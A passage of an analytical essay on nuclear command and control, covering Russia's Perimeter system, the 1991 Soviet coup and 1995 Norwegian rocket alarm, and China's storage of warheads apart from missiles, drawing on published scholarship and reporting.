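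Popular accounts often make Perimeter sound more automatic than it is. Smith's history places a computer at the center of the system and presents it as the real version of the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The film's machine was a set of cobalt bombs that would explode automatically and poison the planet, whereas Perimeter has no bombs of its own and can only order existing missiles to launch. The German broadcaster DW (2025) more accurately calls the system semi-automated.

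### Doomsday machine or safety catch?

Blair revealed Perimeter to the American public in 1993 and called it a doomsday machine. A signal from automated equipment could launch thousands of warheads without any action by the officers in charge of them. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. He thought the United States had a version too, and he wanted both countries to dismantle such arrangements. American commanders had long held predelegated authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This arrangement relied on more people and less equipment than the Soviet system.

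Yarynich had given Blair key details of the system, but he understood its purpose differently. He told Thompson (2009), in *Wired*, that the Soviet Union had it "to avoid a tragic mistake". Leaders who saw an ominous but ambiguous radar signal could turn Perimeter on and wait, rather than launch immediately. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, Perimeter would stand down. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, who said the system was meant to cool down hotheads.

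Blair and Yarynich seem to have compared Perimeter with different alternatives. Perimeter is safer than launch on warning, because it waits for explosions instead of relying on sensors that can give false alarms. It is more dangerous than a system in which nobody can launch once the leaders are gone. Yarynich's argument is therefore strongest if Soviet leaders would otherwise have launched on warning, and Podvig's evidence that they had already decided to ride out an attack weakens it.

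Yarynich and Blair also held more similar views than the labels suggest. Yarynich developed serious doubts about the systems he had helped perfect, and wanted both countries to take their missiles off launch-ready alert. By 2009, he and Blair were urging governments to discuss Perimeter openly.

### Can leaders afford to wait?

Yarynich's case can be tested with a simple timeline. It assumes, in round numbers for illustration, that a submarine missile takes 15 minutes to reach Moscow and that land-based missiles take 30 minutes to reach the silos. Blair's estimates of Russian procedure allow up to four minutes to detect an attack and another four for the leaders to decide, which leaves seven of the first 15 to pass on the order and launch. The five minutes for the crew in the last column is a guess.

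| Minutes after launch | Without any backup | With Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leaders receive the warning | Leaders receive the warning |
| 8 | Last safe moment to order a launch | Leaders activate Perimeter and wait |
| 15, false alarm | Nothing lands, but Russia may already have fired | Nothing lands, and leaders stand the system down |
| 15, real attack | Leaders die, and if they waited, nobody can order retaliation | Leaders die, sensors detect explosions and the links go silent |
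| 20 | Silo missiles are intact but have no orders | The crew launches the command rockets |
| 30 | Warheads hit the silos | Warheads hit the silos, and surviving missiles can still receive the order |

Leaders with Perimeter gain only about seven minutes, from minute 8 to minute 15. More importantly, they no longer have to decide on the basis of a warning. They can wait, which avoids a nuclear war if the alarm is false, and their country can still retaliate after their deaths if it is real.

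The table overstates Perimeter's contribution, since Russia has other reserve posts and channels. It may also assume too fast a response. A missile that took as long to respond as the SS-18 did in the 1984 test would leave its silo at about minute 60, half an hour after the warheads had landed. The test may have included delays that a war would not, but if it did not, nearly all the retaliation would have to come from silos that had survived the attack.

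The argument for waiting assumes that leaders would fire early mainly because they feared losing the ability to order a launch. They might instead fear losing the missiles, which Perimeter does not protect. That danger mattered less to Soviet planners, who were prepared for heavy losses, than to the much weaker Russia that Blair described in the 1990s. Leaders might also hope to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before the enemy could launch them, and waiting would give up that chance.

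Waiting also makes sense only if retaliation would follow. The 1984 exercise showed that the chain could work with one command rocket and one missile when nobody was attacking it. In a war, the command posts would be among the first targets. In a later passage that a reader quotes on Podvig's website, Blair wrote that the radio sites near Moscow had grown vulnerable over twenty years and that Kosvinsky Kamen restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

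The most convincing part of the case is the claim that explosions are better evidence of an attack than warnings. Thompson notes that a detonation on one's own territory is far easier to confirm than a distant launch. But a single explosion might be an accident, and a reserve crew cut off from everyone else would find this harder to judge than the leaders would.

Finally, leaders would have to trust the system while expecting to die within minutes. There is little evidence that they did. The false alarms of the late 1970s and of September 1983 all came before Perimeter entered service, so it can't explain the restraint that officers showed then. Belyakov's complaint suggests that the leadership was not very interested in automated retaliation even in 1985. Podvig told Thompson that Perimeter was "just another cog in the machine". Leaders might still have relied on Perimeter in a crisis. The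 waiting argument describes what the system made possible, but no leader is known to have waited because of it.

### Secrecy and false inputs

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which many commentators have found absurd, because an adversary that doesn't know about a guaranteed response has no reason to give up a plan to kill the leadership. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the line in *Dr. Strangelove* that makes the same point. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping the system secret was "utter stupidity". This objection defeats the case for Perimeter as a deterrent in the 1980s, but it is weaker against Yarynich's other claim, because a system that only Soviet leaders knew about could still reassure them.

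A more serious danger is that a conventional war could create some of the conditions for launch. Bombing or a cyberattack might cut a reserve post off from the General Staff, and a strike on an AI project could do the same if it damaged military networks. Leaders might already have activated the system, since *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* predicts that they would give advance permission fairly early in a conflict. The explosion sensors and the crew would then be the only remaining barriers to launch.

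Conventional bombs alone should not trigger sensors designed to detect several effects of a nuclear explosion, but outsiders do not know how reliable the sensors are. In a limited nuclear exchange, a few real explosions on Russian territory and a communications failure could lead an isolated crew to believe that the country's leaders had been killed, even if the president was alive and trying to end the war.

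### What Russia has disclosed about its present status

Russian officials have seldom spoken about Perimeter. General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that the system was on combat duty, according to *Unintended consequences*, an article in the American conservative outlet The Blaze.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the system in a quarrel with President Trump at the end of July 2025. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, and described it with a phrase that DW translates as "fabled" and The Blaze as "non-existent in nature". On 1 August Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia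 "just in case"* (2025).

The Kremlin then played the matter down. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, emphasised that Putin decides foreign policy and that Putin's position is definitive, according to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025). Medvedev had made a threat in an argument and gave no information about whether the system was active or how it worked.

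Better evidence appeared in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Russian Dossier Center, used more than two million procurement documents to trace a large expansion of Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024. The military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

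The investigators also found publications by Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that staff at the site were preparing to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of carrying out an automatic retaliatory strike.

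Danwatch concluded that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand. Podvig rejects this because nobody had ever switched the system off, and the poster's chronology supports him. He accepts that the upgrade was significant and probably expanded what the facility can do, but sees no sign that its function has changed.

Russian media have been more willing to discuss the system than the government has. Esina's *Russia has modernised the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system* (2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reported the modernisation but attributed the finding to British and Danish journalists. Belkin's *Expert Kazakov* (2026), on the state news site Vesti, quoted the commentator Alexander Kazakov as saying that Perimeter had been modernised, ran around the clock and had never been switched off. Kazakov belongs to a foreign policy council and holds no military command.

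Perimeter is therefore very probably in service. Khalin's statements are the best public evidence that its command post can now work automatically, but neither he nor the Russian government has disclosed whether the post runs in that mode, or who would have to switch it on.

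## Two tests of the Russian system: the 1991 coup and the 1995 rocket alarm

Two episodes in the 1990s give some evidence of how people actually behaved, as opposed to how published descriptions say Russia's launch procedure should work. In August 1991 plotters cut the Soviet president off from his nuclear forces for more than three days, and in January 1995 a Russian radar apparently raised an alarm over a Norwegian research rocket. Most of the details come from testimony, interviews and memoirs. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) warn that people who took part in such events may have an interest in embellishing or lying, and several of the witnesses to these two episodes had good reason to want to look loyal or important.

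### Three days without the president

The plotters wanted to stop President Gorbachev from signing a treaty on 20 August that would have given the Soviet republics more power. Their leaders were the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov (Savranskaya, 2011, *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*). Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, and nine General Staff officers had come with him to operate his Cheget, the briefcase terminal. Prosecutors later took statements from some of these officers. The statements, which Tsypkin translated, show what happened to the briefcase almost hour by hour.

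Three officers at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from the president's house. They took orders only from him, but KGB guards controlled who entered and left the grounds. Off-duty officers stayed at a nearby resort, in rooms with no radio, television or telephone.

At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August the equipment signalled that every link had failed. Only a radio telephone to a local government exchange still worked, and the exchange said it could not reach anyone. Minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had joined the plot, told the head of the watch, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that the communications centre was meant to be off. He said it would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew. Kirillov kept trying to reach Moscow. When he asked the KGB general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards what was going on, the general told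 him it was none of his business. The plotters left soon afterwards without Gorbachev's cooperation.

Colonel Boldyrev of the General Staff heard in Moscow after 5 p.m. that the president's link was down. He asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times. At 7.45 the next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that an "Emergency Committee" was running the country, and he guessed that the rockslide was a cover story.

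At 8.30 a.m. Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow, but he could not get through to them. The General Staff needed the KGB's permission to speak to its own nuclear officers, and a deputy chairman of the KGB allowed the connection only after Boldyrev's superior made a telephone call. In Crimea, guards had turned the relief shift away at the gate. A border guard colonel gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They knew he was well and had been due to fly to Moscow that day.

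The duty shift left the grounds by 2 p.m. and flew to Moscow at 7.40 p.m. in the president's plane. By then the terminal was useless because its memory had gone blank, and the officers handed it to representatives of the General Staff at the airport. This account contradicts reports, such as Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, that the plotters held the release codes for 76 hours. The plotters took the briefcase from Gorbachev, but there is no good evidence that they could have used it.

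### Who could still send orders?

Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, had briefcases of their own. Sokolski and Tertrais report disagreement over whether one holder could authorise a launch alone. If so, a leader of the coup may have been able to authorise one on the evening of 18 August.

Accounts differ on what happened to the remaining two briefcases. Tsypkin, citing Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow deactivated both once Gorbachev's had vanished. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself, which made all three useless and denied the politicians access. He may have been taking credit for what the operators did, or they may have acted on his order. If the operators were following a rule, the procedure worked without anyone having to choose a side. But if Moiseyev made the decision, one general had cut off everyone else's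 access and could presumably have restored it.

Moiseyev's loyalty is in doubt. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters. So did the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), but the newspaper then printed a correction because nobody had established that he supported the plot, and Gorbachev had said that he did not.

Vice President Gennady Yanayev, whom the plotters made acting president, seems never to have received a briefcase. The Soviet succession rules would have entitled him to a reserve one, but only the military could activate it. Tsypkin suggests that the generals were in no hurry to do so because Yanayev was drunk throughout the coup and because Gorbachev or Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president leading the resistance, might soon punish them for it. Blair thought a launch might have been possible if the General Staff had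 given Yanayev a terminal and at least one service commander had cooperated.

According to Tsypkin's "well-informed sources", the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the strategic forces. Soon after the coup, the rocket forces' commander, General Yuri Maksimov, told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that the safeguards ruled out a one-man decision and that he had forbidden anyone to assign his people or equipment to the Emergency Committee (translated in Foreign Broadcast Information Service, *Arms Control*, 1991). Asked about control of the nuclear forces while Gorbachev was isolated, he said he did not know precisely what had happened to the leaders' control devices.

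Maksimov did not mention an agreement with the other commanders. The coup had failed and about thirty senior commanders were losing their posts, so an officer who had helped keep the arsenal from the plotters had a strong reason to say so. Maksimov may still have wanted to keep any agreement secret.

The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, described his role in the coup at parliamentary hearings in February 1992, which are transcribed and translated in the *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996). He said he had told Yazov on 20 August that the army was doing something wrong, and had called for the troops to withdraw on the 21st. Both arguments were about tanks in Moscow, not nuclear weapons. Shaposhnikov had also taken over Yazov's job by the time he testified.

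### Which brake worked?

Nobody is known to have ordered or prepared a nuclear launch during the coup, so it did not test whether the codes would block an unauthorised order or whether commanders would refuse one. The coup offers the best evidence for procedure as a safeguard, because with the terminals out of service, the plotters lacked the normal means of sending the preliminary command that must precede a launch order.

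But the General Staff may not have needed the terminals. Boldyrev's claim that the whole command system depended on the president's terminal is hard to reconcile with his going home for the night. If he believed it at the time, he left thinking that the Soviet Union could not retaliate against a nuclear attack. He may have expected a quick repair, or he may have known that the General Staff had another way to send the order. The second explanation would fit the prosecutor Stepankov's view of the briefcase.

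The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* argues that nobody could launch just by having the codes, because authorised commanders had to use two sets of codes together, in stages, and many officers could have stopped the process. This is convincing if the danger was a few conspirators with a stolen briefcase, but less so if it was a defence minister who could give orders to those officers. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times that people usually worry about losing control of nuclear weapons from below, to terrorists or a mad battery commander, but that "there are no safeguards in any country" if the top leadership becomes desperate.

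Yazov did give one order that affected the nuclear forces. At 6 a.m. on 19 August he told the ministry's leaders to put the armed forces on increased combat readiness. Shaposhnikov testified that this mainly meant guarding bases, and that most districts and fleets carried it out only in part. But General Konstantin Kobets, who led the official inquiry and had sided with Yeltsin during the coup, said at the same hearings that the order had also gone to nuclear missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean, which were loaded for action. He said crews had also hung weapons on aircraft because the plans required it, though no one knew what the alert was for.

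Kobets did not say that the aircraft carried nuclear weapons. Carrying them would have been a striking departure from Soviet practice. According to an *Izvestiya* commentary in the same Foreign Broadcast Information Service collection, American satellites detected no change in the status of Soviet nuclear missiles, and President Bush relied on this when he said there was no cause for concern. But if Kobets was right, an order given for domestic political reasons began to put nuclear forces on alert merely because standing plans linked their alert to that order. A less informed or more frightened foreign government might have seen this as preparation for an attack.

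No false alarm is known to have occurred during those three days, but one would have been a harder test. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, feared that the leadership could not have properly assessed a threat on its radar and satellite pictures. The General Staff's duty officer would have had to set up the emergency conference call without the president, and perhaps with Yazov on the line.

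Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh assured the public on 21 August that the strategic missiles had stayed under the control of "the competent bodies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). He did not name them. On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during the coup. Gorbachev replied "Absolutely", though he had no access to a telephone for most of the coup. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published a record of the conversation. He later promoted the American programme that helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

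Later Russian leaders seem to have treated the coup mainly as a lesson about who should control their bodyguards and communications. Yeltsin broke up the KGB and gave these two jobs to separate agencies. President Putin returned several services to the KGB's main successor, but not these two. Tsypkin, writing in 2004, knew of no change to the nuclear command system itself.

### The Norwegian rocket

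On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a note announcing that scientists would launch three rockets from the Andøya range, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII. The launches could take place on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. The note, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published in full, was largely a warning to shipping. It listed the areas where each stage would fall but not the height the rocket would reach. The ministry told the embassies that they did not need to reply, so Norway could not know whether the warning had reached the people who watched Russia's radars.

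The Black Brant rocket took off at 7.24 a.m. Norwegian time on 25 January 1995 to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. By all indications the system generated an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

A rocket that climbs this high is in flight for a little over 20 minutes. On Blair's timetable for a launch on warning, the leaders would have had to choose within about eight minutes, while the rocket was still climbing. But a radar can predict a rocket's landing point soon after its engines burn out. The last stage of this one was due to fall in the Arctic Ocean, about 1,800 kilometres north of the launch site. Tsypkin writes that the Russians regarded the rocket as a possible threat for only a very few minutes.

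The Russian news agency Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that day that Russia had shot the missile down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders during the incident. His announcement is the main reason the launch became famous.

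### Near-disaster or false alarm?

Many writers treat the launch as a narrow escape. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) describes a scare that began when radar officers saw what looked like a four-stage missile and could not immediately identify it. Chatham House includes it among three cases of near nuclear use whose outcome depended on human judgement. Pelopidas calls it an exemplary case of near use in *The closest we came to nuclear war*, and organised a workshop in London that brought Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event together for the first time.

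Podvig used that workshop's findings in his 2025 reassessment and came to a much calmer conclusion. He thinks Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase on 25 January. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and there is some evidence, from a message Blair sent Podvig in 2014, that on the following day officials showed Yeltsin how his worked. Blair usually took the more alarming view of Russian nuclear control, so he had no obvious reason to play the incident down.

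Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate, because the briefcase had become a symbol of who ruled Russia since the coup. When he had heart surgery in 1996, his staff made a public show of his taking it back from the prime minister as soon as he woke up.

Podvig also argues that even a real activation would not have brought Russia close to a launch. The leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. Even if that command had allowed a reserve post to retaliate, a research rocket could not have met the post's other conditions for launching.

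This argument holds only if Russia would have waited for explosions before firing, and Blair disputed that it would have. If he was right, the minutes after the alarm were more dangerous than Podvig suggests, even with the briefcases closed. Still, the evidence that the alarm led to any step towards a launch is very weak, and "near-disaster" is too strong a term for what is known.

Norway had given five weeks' notice of the launch, but the alarm happened anyway, so the system did not fully work as designed. In 2005 Podvig thought that the Russian bureaucracy might have lost the note, or that someone might have registered it without realizing that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or more previously launched from Andøya. By 2025 he thought it most likely that the note never reached the radar operators. Norway changed its notification procedures after the alarm.

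Podvig interprets the other Soviet false alarms similarly. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so its officers were used to dismissing them. After the September 1983 alarm, a high-level commission reported to the defence minister. It is said to have found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

The habits that led officers to doubt such alarms may not last. Better sensors would probably make them more willing to believe an alarm, including a false one. Officers also expected a long crisis before any attack, but this gives them reason to doubt an alarm only when there is no crisis. In January 1995, relations between Russia and the United States were unusually good. Podvig judges that relations are now more hostile than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

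Russia's policy on warning may also be changing. Its doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as a condition for using nuclear weapons. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or other air and space weapons, without specifying that they must be nuclear. Podvig does not know how far the command procedure has changed to match, but he is sure that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. He also sees some evidence that the risk of escalation over Ukraine has made all sides more careful in judging what they see.

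## China's separation of warheads from missiles

The Soviet Union stopped keeping warheads in separate custody for much of its strategic force in the 1960s, when it began installing them in silos. China still stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, at sites that the missile crews do not run. Only about 34 of the 601 warheads that Kristensen (2026) assigns to China's operational forces may have been on launchers in January 2026, though that estimate is very uncertain. A Chinese leader who wanted to fire more than a few weapons would therefore first have to move warheads from storage to the missiles.

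### Direct command and a force for retaliation

China's nuclear missiles belong to the Rocket Force, a branch of the armed forces that was called the Second Artillery until 2016. It answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), China's highest military body, whose chairman normally also heads the Communist Party. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) traces this arrangement to 1967 regulations through which the CMC took control of the force's development, deployments, movements and operations.

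The army, navy and air force get their orders through regional commands, but the nuclear missile units do not. In 1967 an order went from the Central Military Commission to the missile force's headquarters, then to a missile base and then to a battalion. By 2004 the chain also included the launch company. Regional commanders are not in this chain, so one who was losing a war over Taiwan could not order a nuclear strike to save the campaign.

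According to Cunningham, putting nuclear forces on alert and using nuclear weapons both require authorisation from the Central Military Commission (CMC) and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party. Because the same person normally heads both bodies, requiring approval from both may be a weaker check than it appears.

Chinese leaders could keep strict control of their nuclear weapons because they wanted them only for retaliation, and a force that fires after an attack doesn't have to launch within minutes of a warning. But some of the weapons have to survive the attack, and the leaders have to know that it was nuclear and still be able to send the order to fire. In 1974 China began building a system to detect nuclear explosions, and during the 1980s it linked the reporting centres to the CMC.

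The founders of China's nuclear force did not expect much of it. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapon and missile programmes, wanted a "rudimentary" means of striking back. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, takes this to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible rather than assured. Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that in the long term China's nuclear weapons were just symbolic.

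Wu, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, explains how such a force can still deter. He uses the idea of "first strike uncertainty", the probability that a country striking first will suffer nuclear retaliation. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so at least one missile will probably survive. The numbers are invented, but they show why concealment can matter more than speed to a country that only wants to make an attacker hesitate.

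Wu also points out that adversaries rarely know whether a deployed missile works, so they probably assume it does. This would have helped China for many years. The Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, delayed the command system, and Chinese strategists generally say the missile force could not launch without help from other units until 1984.

That delay suggests that China may have been cautious because for a long time it could not have acted faster. Cunningham, however, thinks that leaders preferred control. Her best evidence is that China kept its warheads separate even though this made the force harder to protect, and even after it probably had technical locks, which would have made separation redundant as a safeguard. This argument depends on how strong the evidence for the locks is. But she also finds that leaders have kept similarly tight control over non-nuclear strategic weapons,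 and that finding does not depend on the locks.

Distrust of the military may now be another reason for keeping warheads separate. President Xi Jinping has purged senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) says this makes it unlikely that the military would receive warheads under normal circumstances.

### From the depot to the launcher

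Most of what outsiders know about how China handles its warheads comes from a 2010 paper by Mark Stokes, a former American defence attaché in Beijing who later ran the Project 2049 Institute, a research organisation. *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd* (Minnick, 2010) reports that Stokes located the central store while reading Chinese-language publications from the armed forces and other government institutions. His account therefore depends on what those institutions allowed to be published. A summary quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010) describes a peacetime system for warheads that is "separate and distinct" from the missile bases and launch brigades.

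The organisation in charge is Base 67, which was called Base 22 when Stokes wrote. It keeps the central stockpile in tunnels under a mountain in Shaanxi province, in the middle of the country. It is also responsible for smaller stores in the areas of the regional missile bases. A warhead on its way to a missile would pass through these steps:

1. The CMC and the Politburo order a higher alert level, which allows Base 67 to release warheads.
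2. Trains and road vehicles carry the warheads to one of the six operations bases, which are in Liaoning, Anhui, Yunnan, Hunan, Henan and Gansu provinces.
3. An equipment inspection unit at the base receives and checks the warheads.
4. Technicians mate the warheads with missiles at or near the missile brigade.
5. The brigade's launch units take mobile missiles to their firing positions.

Cunningham says only that the inspection units "likely" handle the warheads after they arrive, so the third step is less certain than the first. China has roughly 45 missile brigades, some nuclear and some conventional. Each is divided into battalions, companies and platoons, which may be far from the base headquarters.

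Shaanxi is well over 1,000 kilometres from the base in Liaoning, so a train carrying warheads at an average of 50 kilometres an hour would take more than 20 hours. Loading, inspection and mating would take more time. But the base in Henan is much closer, and if the regional stores already held warheads, the first ones might reach a brigade within hours. The delay caused by separation therefore depends largely on how many warheads are in the regional stores, which China does not disclose.

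The last step, launching the missile, needs several vehicles. Wu writes that a launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, included six trucks: one to carry and fire the missile, and one each for fire control, power, power distribution, aiming and inspection. Older liquid-fuelled missiles such as the DF-3 also needed trucks for propellant.

This system resembles the early Soviet one, in which the 12th Main Directorate held the warheads, except that the directorate was outside the missile service, while Base 67 belongs to the Rocket Force. Cunningham notes that the central depot has the same rank as a missile base, so presumably neither commander can give orders to the other, but the Rocket Force's headquarters commands both. Separation is therefore a strong safeguard against a disloyal brigade or base commander, but a weaker one against a conspiracy at the top of the service. That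 may be why the purges matter so much to analysts trying to work out who has the warheads.

The arrangements for submarines are much less clear. The navy commands the ballistic missile submarines, but outsiders do not know what part it plays in handling their warheads.

### Six stages from routine duty to launch

*Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012) gives the fullest account of how China would prepare to fire. It describes four alert levels, followed by two orders to launch. Class 1 is the highest alert. The last column of the table below combines this account with Cunningham's.

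| Stage | Situation | What the missile bases do | Warheads and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing alert | An attack is possible but unlikely | Keep to routine readiness | Warheads stay in storage |
| Class 3 | Intelligence shows that an attack is probable | Speed up launch preparations and tighten security | Warheads probably begin to move |
| Class 2 | An attack is under way, but leaders have not chosen a response | Go to maximum readiness, with air defence and ground troops activated | Mating probably continues |
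| Class 1 | Leaders have decided on a nuclear response | Selected bases get ready to fire | Base commanders gain authority to launch, but only once a firing order arrives |
| Preparatory firing order | The CMC has settled the plan and the targets | Mobile units move to launch sites at set times, and silo crews inspect their missiles | Nobody may fire yet |
| Formal firing order | The CMC gives its final command | Launch | Crews carry out the order |

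Lewis and Xue do not say at which stage warheads leave storage. Cunningham describes a simpler system with three levels, numbered upwards from peacetime: warheads stay apart from the missiles at the first level, units prepare to carry out launch orders at the second, and they are ready to do so at the third. Since Base 67 may send out warheads only when leaders raise the alert level, the two accounts together suggest that warheads start to move at Class 3. Waiting for Class 2 would also make little sense, because the trains would then be travelling during an attack.

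Base commanders receive launch authority at Class 1, but they still need a firing order from the CMC. Cunningham found no evidence of predelegation at any level.

The Standing Committee decides on a nuclear response before Class 1 begins and then hands command authority to the CMC, which works out the operational plan. In Russia, by contrast, leaders might send the preliminary command early in a crisis, before they have decided to retaliate. Under the Chinese sequence, the military has fewer powers while politicians are still deciding, but more remains to be done after they decide.

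In a confirmed emergency, the CMC can shorten the sequence by ordering Class 1, the highest alert level, directly. But any warheads still in Shaanxi would have to be transported to the bases, so a base could receive the order before it had any nuclear warheads to fire.

Crews have little discretion over what to attack or how many weapons to use. The Rocket Force has prepared hundreds of numbered cards, each listing targets, the types and numbers of missiles and warheads, the height of the explosions and the launch sequence. A short, encrypted launch order names the battalions and the cards they are to use, sets a time limit, and includes a plan for the soldiers' escape after firing.

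Orders probably go from the CMC's joint operations centre to the Rocket Force headquarters and then down the chain. Headquarters can also skip levels and send an order straight to a brigade, battalion or company through an automated command network, which the force introduced in all its units in about 1998. Commanders far away can watch launch preparations by live video, which should make it harder for a unit to prepare an unauthorised launch unnoticed. If an attack cuts a unit's communications, officers can deliver orders in person.

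Much of this evidence is old. Lewis and Xue took their description of the alert levels mainly from their 2006 book, which used Chinese sources from 1994 to 2004. Military reforms in 2016 changed the headquarters through which orders pass. The only known alert of China's nuclear missiles was in 1969, so the procedure can't be checked against a recent crisis.

Kristensen's *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* reports that an official Chinese defence paper described for the first time how the nuclear force would raise its alert level step by step in a crisis, partly to deter the adversary. Moving warheads could therefore be a warning as well as a preparation for use, and the adversary would have trouble telling which was meant.

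Lewis and Xue add that a conventional attack on missile silos or command posts might be enough to bring China to Class 1. This would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

### What is known about coded locks

Until the 1990s, China relied mainly on keeping warheads separate from missiles to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launches. In that decade, scientists from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with technical locks. Cunningham, citing a 2001 Washington Post article, writes that the United States did not help with PAL-type devices. She infers that China probably developed its own, received help from Russia, or both.

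The request is good evidence that Chinese weapon scientists wanted better locks. It also suggests that in the 1990s they either had none or were not satisfied with those they had. The case that China built locks after the refusal is weaker. China had the time and the technical skill, and locks would have suited leaders who cared so much about control. But those leaders already kept the warheads away from the crews, so they may not have been in a hurry. Cunningham says that very little is known about China's technical controls or about how it screens and supervises the people who handle its weapons.

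Even if the locks exist, it is unclear where they are and who holds the codes. A lock inside the warhead would guard against the use of a stolen weapon, while a lock on the missile or launcher would only block a launch. The codes could be with the CMC, the Rocket Force headquarters or Base 67. Lewis and Xue report that the content of the formal firing order is said to be the core secret of the nuclear war plan. That secrecy would make sense if the order carried unblocking codes, but also if it contained only targets and times.

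Locks would matter most in a crisis, once technicians have mated the warheads to the missiles and separation is no longer a safeguard. If China has no reliable locks, its control would be very tight in peacetime but much looser after Class 3.

Speed may now matter more to the Rocket Force than it used to. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that in November 2025 a publication of China's National Defense University praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. These measures may not have been locks on weapons, since computer networks have security measures too. But praising their removal fits poorly with the traditional order of priorities.

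### What separation prevents

Separation is most effective against unauthorised use in peacetime. A rogue battalion commander would need Base 67 to release a warhead, a transport unit to move it, an inspection unit to accept it and technicians to attach it to the missile. Each would want to see an order, and any of them could report that something was wrong. A PAL guards against the same danger with a single device that a skilled crew might defeat, but no crew can use a warhead that is hundreds of kilometres away.

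Separation also reduces the risk of some accidents. A missile that burns or explodes during training normally has no warhead on it, though crews may have used real ones in a few exercises, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But moving many warheads and attaching them to missiles quickly in a crisis creates risks that keeping missiles assembled would avoid. Crews would work under pressure, and probably with less practice than soldiers who handle warheads every day.

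Chinese leaders would have more time than Russian leaders to find out that a warning was false. If a radar wrongly showed incoming missiles on an ordinary day, Chinese leaders could not immediately retaliate with the weapons in storage, even if they believed the warning. By the time the warheads were ready, they would know the warning was false because nothing had exploded. This protection weakens as China takes warheads out of storage, and might disappear in a severe crisis.

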